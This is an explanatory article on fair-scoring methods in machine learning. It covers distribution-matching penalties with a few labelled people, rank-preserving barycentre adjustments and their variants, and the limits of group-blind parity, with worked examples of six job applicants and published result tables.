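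The average bias was $0.2x_1+0.2x_2+x_1x_2$. The product term, which represents bias from two causes at once, such as age and financial status, can be very large. With the cone, people at all four corners have a fair score of 4.2, but their average biased scores are 14.4 at $(3,3)$, 12.0 at $(-3,-3)$ and −4.8 at the other two corners.

With the penalty alone, the network found the right values for the cone but put them in the wrong places, swapping the upper and lower parts of the grid. It also misplaced the values of the waves. The researchers then repeated the training with the fair scores of 100 randomly chosen people, 1% of the population, and $\lambda=1$. The next table gives the average squared errors, recalculated from the totals in the paper.

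| Fair score | Labelled people | Error if everyone gets the average | Error on training population | Error on test population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 0 | 7.2 | Very small | 0.054 |
| Cone | 100 | 0.75 | 0.0007 | 0.012 |
| Waves | 100 | 0.88 | 0.006 | 0.57 |

The labels solved the problem for the cone. For the waves, they worked on the training population but not on the test population, where the error was still about two-thirds of the error a constant score would give. Brotto and colleagues call this test estimate "very precise" and report its error as 0.52, but their total of 5,711.917 over 10,000 people gives 0.57.

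### How many labels does it take?

The researchers also varied the number of labelled people and ran each setting ten times. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across those runs.

| Labelled people | Share of population | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.710 ± 0.121 | 0.909 ± 0.221 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.276 ± 0.105 | 0.642 ± 0.293 |
| 40 | 0.4% | 0.115 ± 0.123 | 0.506 ± 0.245 |
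| 60 | 0.6% | 0.054 ± 0.069 | 0.338 ± 0.238 |
| 80 | 0.8% | 0.013 ± 0.011 | 0.375 ± 0.261 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.009 ± 0.005 | 0.321 ± 0.122 |

The paper does not say which fair score these runs used. It was probably the waves, because the last row is much closer to the earlier results for the waves than to those for the cone.

To judge these errors, it helps to know the variance of that fair score. Because both attributes take the same values, the averages of $\sin^2(x_1^2)$ and $\cos^2(x_2^2)$ add up to exactly 1. The averages of $\sin(x_1^2)$ and $\cos(x_2^2)$ are about 0.26 and 0.22, so the variance is

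$$1 - 0.26^2 - 0.22^2 \approx 0.88.$$

This is the error from giving everyone the average score. If the network had the right scores in a completely random order, the expected error would be twice as large, about 1.8. More generally, when the corrected scores have exactly the fair distribution, the average squared error is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\rho$ is the correlation between corrected and fair scores. An error of 0.71 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. Without labels, the order was far from random, but the scores were only slightly more accurate than a constant. On the test population they were no more accurate than a constant, whose error there would be between 0.88 and 0.94, depending on the shift.

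Labelling 20 people reduced the training error by 61%, and labelling 100 reduced it by almost 99%. The test error showed no clear improvement after 60 labels and remained at about a third of the variance. The training error matters mainly to an employer who wants to correct the scores of a fixed pool of applicants, while the test error matters to one who wants to use the model on next year's applicants.

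Brotto and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the penalty because the labels were few and randomly chosen, but the table does not show how much the penalty contributed. Testing this would require training the same network on the same labels without the penalty, and they report no such run.

### What the theorem guarantees

Brotto and colleagues also prove a theorem about their objective, adapted from work on image reconstruction by Mukherjee, Carioni and colleagues (2021), *End-to-end reconstruction meets data-driven regularization for inverse problems*.

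Write $E(\theta)$ for the squared error on the labelled people and $W(\theta)$ for the distance between the distributions. Let $\theta^*$ be the setting of the network that minimises $E+\lambda W$. By definition, no other setting does better:

$$E(\theta^*) + \lambda W(\theta^*) \le E(\theta) + \lambda W(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Now choose a setting $\theta_L$ that fits every label perfectly, so that $E(\theta_L)=0$. Since $W(\theta^*)$ cannot be negative, dropping it from the left-hand side gives

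$$E(\theta^*) \le \lambda W(\theta_L).$$

In the same way, a setting $\theta_W$ that matches the fair distribution perfectly has $W(\theta_W)=0$, which gives

$$W(\theta^*) \le \frac{E(\theta_W)}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose A is the only labelled person among the six applicants. A model that gives A 70 and leaves the others with their biased scores fits the label and is 5 points from the fair reference. With $\lambda=1$, the theorem limits the squared error on A to at most 5 in the best solution, so A's score is within about 2.2 points of 70.

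For the other five applicants, the theorem limits only the distribution of scores. Even if both terms are zero, 30 assignments of scores are still possible, and in some of them B has 70 and F has 50. In a population of 10,000 with 100 labels, 9,900 people could still exchange scores without changing either term.

The theorem also describes the best possible setting of the network, and gradient descent may stop at a local minimum instead.

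### Smoothness has to spread the labels

A label can help the network score an unlabelled person only if the network applies what it learned from that label to other people. Brotto and colleagues say that their network does this because it is built from ReLUs, units that output $\max(0,x)$. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its output follows a straight line or a flat plane over small regions, so the fair score at one point helps it estimate the scores nearby. They warn that a fair score with sudden jumps could require many more labels.

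Suppose a seventh applicant, G, also has a career gap and a biased score of 45. A model might learn from A's label to add 30 points for a career gap, which would raise G's score to 75. This is correct if the gap lowered G's score by 30 points too. If it lowered G's score by only 5 points, the fair score is 50, and the correction increases the error from 5 points to 25.

How close a person's fair score is to that of the nearest label depends on how far away the label is. With 100 random labels on the two-attribute grid, the average distance is about 0.3. The cone's score can change by at most about 0.3 over that distance, so the nearest label gives a good estimate. The waves change faster. The term $\sin(x_1^2)$ rises from −1 to 1 as $x_1$ goes from 2.17 to 2.80, so the scores of two people 0.3 apart can easily differ by 1. This fits the larger errors the researchers found for the waves.

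Real applicants have more than two attributes, which makes labels sparser. One hundred labels over two attributes correspond to a ten by ten grid. To get the same spacing with five attributes, the employer would need 100,000 ($10^5$) labels. The employer might need far fewer if the fair score depended on the attributes in a simple way, for example if every career gap needed the same correction.

### When the fair score changes

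Ideas of fairness change, so Brotto and colleagues tested whether their network could adapt. They trained it for 20,000 passes and changed the height of the fair score's waves every 5,000. The errors jumped at each change and then fell quickly. In a harder version with 40,000 passes, the waves changed from $\sin(x_1^2)+\cos(x_2^2)$ to $\sin(4x_1^2)+\cos(4x_2^2)$ in four stages. The researchers report that the network again estimated each fair score precisely, without more labelled pairs.

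The objective includes the fair scores, so each change gave the network a new reference distribution and new fair scores for the labelled people. The experiment therefore shows that the network can be retrained when someone provides new fair scores. An employer would still have to notice that the old standard was out of date and assess the labelled people again.

The harder version is also difficult to explain by smoothness. Near the edge of the grid, the narrowest waves complete a cycle in about 0.26 units, or roughly four people. If 1% of the population had labels, the nearest labeled person would be 0.3 units away on average. That label would be almost no help in predicting a person's fair score, so the network must have had another source of information.

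### A possible explanation in the software

The researchers calculated the distance with GeomLoss, a software library that compares sets of points. Another library, POT (Python Optimal Transport), has an interface to GeomLoss that gives each row of data equal weight (*Source code for ot.bregman._geomloss*), so a row counts as one point however many numbers it contains.

If the researchers' program passed all 1,000 scores to GeomLoss as a single row, the library would have compared two points with 1,000 coordinates each. The distance between those points depends on how far each person's corrected score is from that person's fair score. The penalty, which was meant to compare distributions, would then have used everyone's fair score as a label, which would explain why it succeeded in the one-attribute experiment.

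The two-attribute results are consistent with a similar effect. If each of the grid's 100 rows counted as one point, the penalty would fix the order of the scores within each row and leave only the order of the rows open. Whole sections of the grid could then change places, as the upper and lower parts of the cone did. For the waves, randomly shuffling whole rows gives an expected error of 0.73 if the people in a row share the same $x_1$, and 1.03 if they share the same $x_2$. The table shows an error of 0.71 without labels. One hundred labels would also help much more, because there would be an average of one per row.

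This explanation is a conjecture, and the match with 0.71 could be a coincidence. The paper defines the distance over individual scores, but only the original program could show whether the calculation followed that definition. If it did not, the experiments overstate how well a few labels work alongside a true distribution-matching penalty.

### What an employer would need

All of these experiments used synthetic data, and Brotto and colleagues left tests on real data for future work. Brotto's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Inverse problems applied to blind source separation and fair machine learning*, also includes the method, again with synthetic data. The study seems to have remained a working paper. FAPESP, the research foundation that funded the doctorate, lists three other publications on its page for the grant, *Antisparsity and Equity in signal processing*, but no journal version of this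 one. Loubes and Risser later returned to continuous attributes with Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025). In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, they studied how to divide people into groups by skin tone and applied their grouping method to face analysis.

To use the 2024 method in hiring, an employer would need a reference distribution. In the simulations, the researchers built it from the whole population's fair scores, which they knew because they had generated them. The employer could try to estimate it from the labelled people instead, but the experiments did not test how well this works.

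The employer would also need accurate fair scores for the labelled people. Brotto and colleagues suggest that experts could study a small sample of people and assign each the score they deserve. The simulation did not test whether experts can do this, because its labels contained no errors. With real labels, smoothness would spread the experts' mistakes to similar people along with their corrections.

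The choice of whom to label matters too. The researchers chose people at random, which spread the labels across the whole population. An employer usually knows most about the people it has already hired, whom the biased scores favoured. If none of them has a career gap, the employer cannot learn from their labels how much a career gap should count. The researchers planned to study which people would be most useful to label.

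If the network does take the whole population as one input, it also cannot score a single new applicant, because it needs a list of the same length in the same order. Such a list is easy to produce for evenly spaced simulated people but not for job applicants who arrive one at a time.

Other researchers have tried to recover hidden fair labels without any labelled pairs. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* assumes that someone who meant to label people accurately, but was biased against certain groups, overwrote the correct labels. Under that assumption, a developer can correct the bias by giving some training examples more weight than others, without changing the labels. This avoids the cost of expert assessments, but the result depends on whether the assumption is right. A few reliable labelled pairs would let the developer check it.

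## When is it enough to keep people in their existing order?

Labelled pairs are expensive, but the biased scores already give an employer some information about who should get which score, because they rank people. The most common way to choose one assignment is to keep this ranking within each group and change only the scores' values.

The method works on the output of any finished model. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, describe it in two steps. Find the person's rank within their own group, meaning the share of the group with the same score or a lower one. Then look up the score at that rank in every group and average these scores, weighting each group by its size:

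$$g(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f(x,s))\big).$$

Here $f(x,s)$ is the original score of a person with features $x$ in group $s$, and $F_s$ turns that score into a rank within the group. $Q_{s'}(u)$ is the score at rank $u$ in group $s'$, and $p_{s'}$ is that group's share of the population. Every group ends up with the same score distribution, which is the barycentre under the squared Wasserstein-2 distance.

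Applicant A has the lowest score among the women, 40, and the lowest score among the men is 60. Each group makes up half the applicants, so A gets the average, 50. B and C get 60 and 70, and the men get 50, 60 and 70. With a very large $\lambda$, the group-matching penalty produced the same three scores in each group, but it assigned them correctly only for the men and gave all three women the wrong ones.

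The adjusted scores depend on group sizes. If there were two men for every woman, with the same two distributions, A would get $\tfrac13 \times 40 + \tfrac23 \times 60 = 53.3$. Chzhen and colleagues note that when the scores are salaries, such an adjustment can cost an employer money. In thousands, A and D together would earn 100 before the adjustment and 106.7 after. But there would be two men at D's rank for every woman at A's, and those three people would earn 160 both before and after. The average salary over the whole workforce would not change.

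### Why this changes the scores least

Chzhen and colleagues proved that no other rule satisfying demographic parity has a smaller average squared change from the original scores. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020) independently reached the same result in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*.

The proof has two parts. The first assumes that the values a group will receive are already fixed. The assignment with the smallest sum of squared score changes then keeps everyone in order, because giving the higher of two values to the person with the lower score always increases that sum. The prediction loss puts scores in the order of the labels for the same reason.

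Under parity, people at the same rank $u$ in different groups must receive the same new score $v$. The total $\sum_s p_s (Q_s(u)-v)^2$ is smallest when $v$ is the weighted average of the groups' original scores at that rank. These averages never fall as the rank rises, so they form a valid set of sorted scores.

For two groups, the smallest possible average squared change is $p_0 p_1 W_2^2$. For the six applicants it is $\tfrac14 \times 400 = 100$ per person, or 600 in total. The next table compares this minimum with the change from two other ways of assigning the same values to the women, while the men keep 50, 60 and 70.

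| Scores for A, B and C | Total squared change | Total squared error against fair scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70 (existing order) | 600 | 600 |
| 70, 60, 50 (order reversed) | 1,400 | 200 |
| 70, 50, 60 (fair scores) | 1,200 | 0 |

The theorem concerns the middle column. It starts from the best prediction of the labels, so when the labels are biased, the rule stays as close as possible to the biased scores. In this example, even reversing the women's order would bring their scores closer to the fair ones.

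The formula assumes that no two people in a group have exactly the same score. Chzhen and colleagues therefore add a tiny random number to each score, for example up to 0.00001 in either direction, to break ties. They then estimate the ranks and values from people whose group is known but who need no labels. Across all cutoffs, the largest gap between two groups in the share of people below the cutoff is on average at most

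$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{N+1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of unlabelled people in the smaller sample. With 9,999 people the limit is 0.06. This guarantee holds for any population and any starting model. It would hold even if the original scores were random numbers, so it offers no evidence that people are in the right order.

### When the existing order is right

Suppose that fair scores have the same distribution in every group, and that bias turns a fair score $f$ in group $s$ into $h_s(f)$. If $h_s$ is an increasing function, people with higher fair scores still have higher biased scores within their group. The score at rank $u$ in group $s$ is then $h_s(Q(u))$, where $Q(u)$ is the fair score at that rank. Substituting this into the formula shows that a person with fair score $f$ receives

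$$\bar h(f) = \sum_s p_s\, h_s(f).$$

This function is increasing and the same for everyone, so the adjustment puts the whole population in the right order, including people from different groups.

Two common forms of bias meet this condition. A shift takes the same number of points from everyone in a group. A stretch multiplies everyone's distance from some central score by the same positive factor, as when a manager avoids giving women very high or very low ratings. More complicated distortions also qualify if they don't change the order.

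The values are right only if the distortions cancel out, so that $\bar h(f)=f$, as they would if the women had each lost 10 points and the men had each gained 10. If the women had each lost 20 and the men had the right scores, everyone would end up 10 points too low. An employer choosing the top three would still choose the right people, but one with a fixed cutoff might reject people who should pass.

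Bias that affects some members of a group more than others can break the order. One person stays ahead of another only if their fair lead is larger than the extra points they lose to bias. For example, if A should be 20 points ahead of B and 10 ahead of C, but bias takes 30 more points from A than from either of them, A ends up behind both.

The employer cannot tell from the scores which kind of bias is present. The next table gives three possible histories that all lead to biased scores of 40, 50 and 60.

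| Points lost by A, B and C | Fair scores | Scores after adjustment | Women with the right score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 50, 60, 70 | 50, 60, 70 | 3 |
| 20, 0, 10 | 60, 50, 70 | 50, 60, 70 | 1 |
| 30, 0, 0 | 70, 50, 60 | 50, 60, 70 | 0 |

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, formalizes this problem. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. Silva supposes that everyone has two potential scores, one for each group they might have belonged to, and that these follow bell curves with a correlation of $\rho$. The model subtracts the group's average from each person's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives both groups the same distribution and keeps the order of people within each group.

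If a woman's standardised score is $z$, her standardised score as a man would have been $\rho z$ on average, with a variance of $1-\rho^2$. If $\rho=1$, it would have been exactly $z$, because the men's scores are then a shifted and stretched version of the women's. If $\rho=0.5$ and she is one standard deviation above the women's average, she would on average have been only half a standard deviation above the men's average, though her own score could easily have been quite different.

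Nobody observes both potential scores for the same person, so more data would not reveal $\rho$. Silva shows that, in a related model, even an experiment that changed people's groups could not reveal it.

Silva was responding to Rosenblatt and Witter, who argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) that anyone can turn a model with parity into a counterfactually fair one by treating its output as the hidden trait on which fair decisions should depend. Silva objects that a number does not become the cause of a person's results just because a developer labels it that way. For the six applicants, Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would mean treating A's merit as 50 because the adjustment produced a 50.

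Adjusted scores with the fair distribution are more accurate than giving everyone the average score only if their correlation with the fair scores is above ½. For the three women the correlation is −½, and the average squared error is 200, compared with 66.7 if each received 60. But an employer who has to choose someone can't give everyone the same score, and choosing by scores that have a positive correlation with the fair ones is generally better than a lottery, even if the correlation is below ½.

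### Closing only part of the gap

Some methods keep the order but move the scores only part of the way. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, combine each person's original score $y$ with the fully adjusted score $g$:

$$y_\theta = (1-\theta)\,y + \theta\,g.$$

At $\theta=0$ the scores stay as they are, which Zehlike and colleagues connect to the view that the scores describe people correctly. At $\theta=1$ the groups have the same distribution, which they connect to the view that the groups are really alike and any difference between their original distributions comes from bias or other outside causes. A value in between reflects a belief that bias explains part of the difference.

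An organisation can also choose $\theta$ to meet a legal threshold, such as the 80% minimum for disparate impact. It can use different values for different groups, such as a higher one for people who face several kinds of discrimination. Zehlike and colleagues warn that if a usually disadvantaged group happens to do better than the others, a high $\theta$ pulls its scores down.

The formula gives A a score of $40+10\theta$. No value of $\theta$ raises A above 50 or moves A out of last place among the women. The method assumes that bias varies in strength between groups, but not that it varies within them.

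Zehlike and colleagues include a measure of individual fairness. For every pair of people in a group, it compares the difference between their scores before and after the adjustment. All three women gain 10 points, so these differences stay the same and the measured unfairness is zero, although every woman has the wrong score. Zehlike and colleagues defend using the original scores as the baseline because nobody has an objective measure of merit for thousands of applicants. They add that the original scores must be reasonably close to the truth, and that an organisation should abandon a model whose scores are not.

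Wang and colleagues instead let the developer set a maximum distance between the groups. Let $\bar Q$ be the weighted average of the two groups' scores at each rank, and $\Delta$ the gap between them. With asterisks for the original values, the average squared change is

$$\|\bar Q^*-\bar Q\|^2 + p_0p_1\|\Delta^*-\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ means the average square over all ranks. Changing the average would add to the cost without bringing the groups closer, so the best solution leaves it alone and reduces only the gap.

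With a maximum distance of 10 points, the women get 45, 55 and 65 and the men get 55, 65 and 75. This halves the gap with a total squared change of 150, a quarter of what full parity requires. Setting $\theta$ to ½ gives the same scores. More generally, with two groups, partial repair meets a limit on the Wasserstein-2 distance with the smallest total squared change.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the order within each group stays the same whatever limit the developer chooses, because each small rise in a group's adjusted scores is a weighted sum of the rises in the two original lists, with no negative weights. This holds for all three distances they study. For example, a limit on the largest gap at any rank reduces larger gaps to the limit and leaves the rest unchanged. In one representative run of a simulation where the groups differed most among high scorers, this rule left about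 62% of ranks unchanged.

A test of the approach used 2018 survey data for 207,019 adults in California to predict income, comparing White with non-White people. Full parity reduced the distance between the groups by more than 90% on new data, while the share of the variation in log income that the model explained fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 58.2%. Halving the distance instead avoided about 61% of that loss. When White, Black and Asian adults were separate groups, the largest gap was always between Black and Asian people. Comparing each group with White people alone would have missed this gap.

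These accuracy figures compare predictions with recorded incomes. They show that the adjustment preserves most of the information in the original predictions, but not that the adjusted predictions match what each person would have earned without discrimination.

The adjustment is also uneven across groups. With two groups, each group's scores move in proportion to the other group's size, so the smaller group's scores move further. In a simulation with three groups making up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, halving the gap moved the smallest group's scores almost three times as far as the largest group's. If members of the smaller group are in the wrong order, the larger adjustment does not correct that order.

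*FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) limits the adjustment in another way, by changing only the highest scores in the disadvantaged group, up to a share the developer chooses. It leaves the other group's scores unchanged. The method is designed for risk scores, such as those hospitals use to decide which patients need attention first. In hiring, it could leave out the people whom bias has harmed most. If the top third of the women received the top man's score, C would go from 60 to 80 and A would stay at 40.

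### Scores made of several parts

Many systems combine several scores, and adjusting each one separately may not be enough. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021) considers a system that ranks books by multiplying the chance of a click by the expected rating.

| Book | Author | Chance of a click | Expected rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
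| 2 | Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 4 | White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

When the books are ranked by clicks alone or by ratings alone, those by non-white authors come first and last, so the two groups are about equally visible. Multiplying clicks by ratings puts both books by white authors at the top. The result depends on which clicks go with which ratings, which the separate lists do not show.

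Wang, Thain and colleagues simulated an adjustment that gives each member of one group the score of the person at the same rank in the other. They measured the gap in visibility between the groups on a scale from 0 to 1. When scores on the two parts were independent, adjusting both parts reduced the gap from 0.53 to 0.04. When high scores on one part went with low scores on the other in the disadvantaged group, the gap fell only from 0.54 to 0.25. The adjustment worked better than that on German credit data, where applying it to all four parts reduced the gap from 0.22 to 0.07.

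### Keeping the order as a fairness requirement

The rank adjustment uses each person's group to score them, which the law may not allow. A network trained to satisfy parity without using group membership at scoring time can reorder people within a group. *Within-group fairness* (Kim, Yu and Kim, 2023) treats this as a separate form of unfairness. It requires a model trained for parity to rank the members of each group in the same order as a model trained without the parity constraint.

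For yes-or-no decisions, Kim, Yu and Kim count the people whose result changes in the wrong direction. Parity requires more acceptances in the group with the lower acceptance rate, so nobody in that group should go from yes to no, and nobody in the other group should go from no to yes. They add a term to the training objective that discourages such changes. They also test a version with no set direction, which penalizes changes only when people in the same group move both ways.

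The next table gives their results for a neural network on 16,281 people from the Adult census data.

| Training objective | Yes to no in the lower-rate group | No to yes in the higher-rate group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity only | 13 | 86 | 0.837 |
| Parity and order, no set direction | 27 | 31 | 0.840 |
| Parity and order, set direction | 18 | 28 | 0.839 |

The directional term reduced the total from 99 to 46 without a loss of accuracy, although the number in the lower-rate group rose slightly.

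Changes were much more common in the scores themselves. In a separate experiment, Kim, Yu and Kim trained networks whose average scores had to be nearly equal across groups. They compared each network's ranking with that of a network trained without this constraint, using Kendall's tau, which they define as the share of same-group pairs that both networks rank the same way. They also report AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with a positive label above a random person with a negative one.

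| Data | Order kept, parity only | Order kept, with order term | AUC, parity only | AUC, with order term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.805 | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| Bank marketing | 0.671 | 0.761 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Law school | 0.640 | 0.738 | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| COMPAS reoffending | 0.561 | 0.623 | 0.753 | 0.766 |

By that definition, parity training changed the order of about a fifth of pairs in the income data and more than two-fifths in the COMPAS data. The order term reversed some of these changes and slightly improved AUC in all four cases. Kim, Yu and Kim attribute the improvement partly to the term pulling scores back towards those of the unconstrained model, which should predict the recorded labels best. If the labels are biased within groups, this also brings back some of that bias.

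Some fairness criteria other than parity can conflict with this requirement. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) defines within-group fairness as selecting only people who have a higher predicted chance of success than everyone rejected from their group. Under certain criteria, the most profitable rule breaks this condition. For example, one criterion requires the people selected from each group to succeed at the same rate. If one group's selected members would otherwise succeed too often, the rule may meet the criterion by selecting weaker candidates from that group and rejecting stronger ones.

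Researchers also use "within-group" to describe how unevenly a group's members benefit. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) divides inequality in how people are treated into a part between groups and a part within them. Comparisons of group averages miss the within-group part, but that part doesn't measure whether the model has kept members in their existing order.

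The main argument for requiring a stable order is transparency. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that unexplained changes of rank can hide technical errors, and that people are more likely to trust a system if they still outscore the same members of their group after the correction. They found that existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness produced very unstable orders. Two simple methods that keep the order by design were fairer, more accurate and faster on several datasets. One standardises scores within each group, then rescales them to the overall average and spread. For the six applicants, it gives each group scores of 44.2, 60 and 75.8. This satisfies parity, but the total squared change is 735 instead of 600.

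The requirement makes sense only if the original order deserves protection. Kim, Yu and Kim assume that there is no historical bias between members of the same group. They call this assumption "not too absurd" and say it needs more debate. It is a strong assumption in hiring, where a penalty for career gaps or disability affects some women much more than others. The six applicants' fair scores would fail the requirement, because only one of the three pairs of women, B and C, keeps its order from the biased scores. Training with the order term would therefore penalize a network for giving A the 70 points she should have.

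## What happens when the model may not use group membership?

A method needs each person's group membership to keep people in order within their group. Applicants C and D both have a biased score of 60. The rank adjustment gives C 70 because she is the highest-scoring woman, and D 50 because he is the lowest-scoring man. A group-blind model does not receive group membership when it scores people, so it cannot distinguish C from D by their scores.

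If the model has only the biased scores, it must give C and D the same new score. If it also keeps each group in order, that score is the highest among the women and the lowest among the men. Parity requires both groups to have the same three scores, so a model that achieves parity and keeps each group in order must give all six applicants the same score.

### Other features as a substitute for group

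A blind model can get closer to parity if it has proxies, which are other features that correlate with group membership. Suppose the employer also records hair length, and the model adds one point per centimetre.

| Applicant | Group | Biased score | Hair length (cm) | New score | Fair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Women | 40 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| B | Women | 50 | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| C | Women | 60 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
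| D | Men | 60 | 10 | 70 | 50 |
| E | Men | 70 | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| F | Men | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 |

The groups now have the same scores, and the model never received anyone's gender. But B has overtaken C because of a 20-centimetre difference in hair length.

Here every woman has longer hair than every man. Most proxies are weaker, which makes the side effects larger. Suppose 60% of women and 20% of men have long hair, hair length is unrelated to scores within each group, and men score 20 points higher on average. Each point the model adds for long hair raises the women's average by 0.6 and the men's by 0.2, so it narrows the gap by 0.4 points. To close the whole gap, the model must add 20/0.4 = 50 points for long hair. If 45% of women and 40% of men had long hair, it would have to add 400.

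A simpler idea is to guess each person's group and then apply the usual correction for that group. In the first version of the example, the model would add 10 points for long hair and subtract 10 for short hair. This 20-point difference closes only 8 points of the gap. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach generally fails to reach parity. On data about crime in 1,994 US communities, the approach also gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than an existing method designed for blind prediction.

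### Work experience and hair length

The hair example comes from *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* by Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017). They studied methods that use group membership during training but not when scoring people. They simulated 2,000 job applicants and used 70% of them for training. The simulated women averaged 5 years of work experience and the men averaged 11. The women also had longer hair, which had played no part in past hiring.

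Past hiring depended only on experience. With $w$ years of it, the chance of having been hired was

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,25.5-2.5w}}.$$

This is about 5% at 9 years and 99% at 12 years. Across the simulated population, it is roughly 15% of women and 54% of men.

Lipton and colleagues then trained a classifier with a method that limits the correlation between group and score. This is a weaker constraint than matching whole distributions, but a blind model still needs proxies to satisfy it. The classifier brought women's hiring rate to 105% of men's by favouring long hair. As a result, it rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old practice would have hired, and selected several long-haired men with too little experience.

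Lipton and colleagues describe the hair-length case as a toy example. Their next experiment used more ordinary features, from about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large US university over 11 years. The features included country of origin, research interests and scores on the GRE, a standard admissions test. Faculty reviewers had judged whether each applicant was above the bar, and the admission rates for women and men were within one percentage point of each other.

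To create a known bias, the researchers changed the labels of 25% of the admitted women to "reject". (The paper's formula would change 75%, which appears to be a mistake.) They trained two models on these labels, one without a fairness constraint and one with the same blind method as before, and tested both on the held-out half of the applicants.

The features predicted gender only weakly. A model trained to predict gender from them had an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The blind method still used this information. It changed 43 applicants from "admit" to "reject", 38 men and 5 women. All five women had features more typical of male applicants. Many of the applicants who gained a place were men with features more typical of women.

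These five women are a small share of the roughly 4,500 test applicants, but the correction was supposed to help women, and it rejected them because they resembled men. The correction was also modest. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's, the figure without a constraint, to 77.6%, which was the most the blind method could achieve.

Lipton and colleagues compared this with separate cutoffs for women and men. At the same accuracy, separate cutoffs reached 78.3%, a negligible improvement. But they could reach almost 100% with less than a 1% further loss of accuracy, which the blind method could not do however much accuracy it lost.

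The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets. Each percentage below is the protected group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's.

| Data | Protected attribute | No correction | Blind method | Separate cutoffs, same accuracy as blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gender | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Bank marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
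| Credit default | Gender | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee attrition | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer attrition | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

The blind method moved away from parity in the income and credit data, and in the credit data it also reduced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74. Lipton and colleagues attribute the credit result to the method's approximations, so a better blind method might do more. But they also prove that no blind method can be more accurate than separate cutoffs that select the same share of each group. Separate cutoffs take the people with the highest predicted chance of success in each group, so any other selection of the same size replaces some of them with people who have a lower chance.

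The proof measures accuracy against the available labels. If those labels are biased within a group, the most accurate selection reproduces that bias. With separate cutoffs, A would still be the last woman the employer selected. The admissions experiment avoided this problem because the researchers randomly chose which labels to change. That reduced every admitted woman's chance of a positive label by the same proportion, so it did not change which women had the best chances.

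### The best possible blind rule

A better algorithm would still have to guess people's groups. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, worked out the most accurate blind rule under parity for two groups, assuming complete knowledge of the population.

For a yes-or-no decision, let $\eta(x)$ be the predicted chance of success of a person with features $x$, and let $c$ be the ordinary cutoff. Define

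$$\Delta(x) = \frac{P(\text{man}\mid x)}{P(\text{man})} - \frac{P(\text{woman}\mid x)}{P(\text{woman})}.$$

This number is positive if the features are more typical of men and negative if they are more typical of women. If $g(x)$ is 1 for people the model accepts and 0 for the rest, the average of $g(x)\Delta(x)$ over the population equals the men's acceptance rate minus the women's. Accepting someone with a large positive $\Delta$ therefore widens the gap, and accepting someone with a negative $\Delta$ narrows it. The best rule balances this effect against the person's chance of success. It accepts people for whom

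$$\eta(x) \ge c + \kappa\,\Delta(x),$$

where $\kappa$ is whatever number makes the two acceptance rates equal.

Suppose the groups are the same size, $c$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 0.1. A person who, judging by their features, has an 80% chance of being a man has a $\Delta$ of 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 and needs a predicted chance of success of at least 0.62. Someone with an 80% chance of being a woman needs only 0.38. So a woman with male-typical features and a predicted chance of 0.6 fails, while a man with female-typical features and a predicted chance of 0.4 passes.

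*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this kind of result to several protected attributes at once. The correction to each person's cutoff is again a weighted sum of the probabilities that the person belongs to particular groups.

For scores on a continuous scale, Divol and Gaucher show that the best blind score depends only on $\eta(x)$, which is now the predicted score, and $\Delta(x)$. The rule pairs people whose features are typical of men with people whose features are typical of women, and gives both members of a pair the same new score. This score is closer to the original score of the person whose group is harder to guess. For example, suppose one person has a score of 70 and an 80% chance of being a man, and the other has a score of 50 and a 60% chance of being a woman. Their values of $\Delta$ are 1.2 and −0.4, and both receive 55, so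 the first loses 15 points and the second gains 5. Changing the scores of people with ambiguous features does little for parity, so the rule mostly changes the scores of people whose features are typical of one group.

Divol and Gaucher also prove a general version of the argument about C and D. Suppose every combination of features can occur in both groups, and the best blind prediction does not already satisfy parity. Then no blind rule that satisfies parity, even a less accurate one, can keep everyone in the order of the original predictions within their group.

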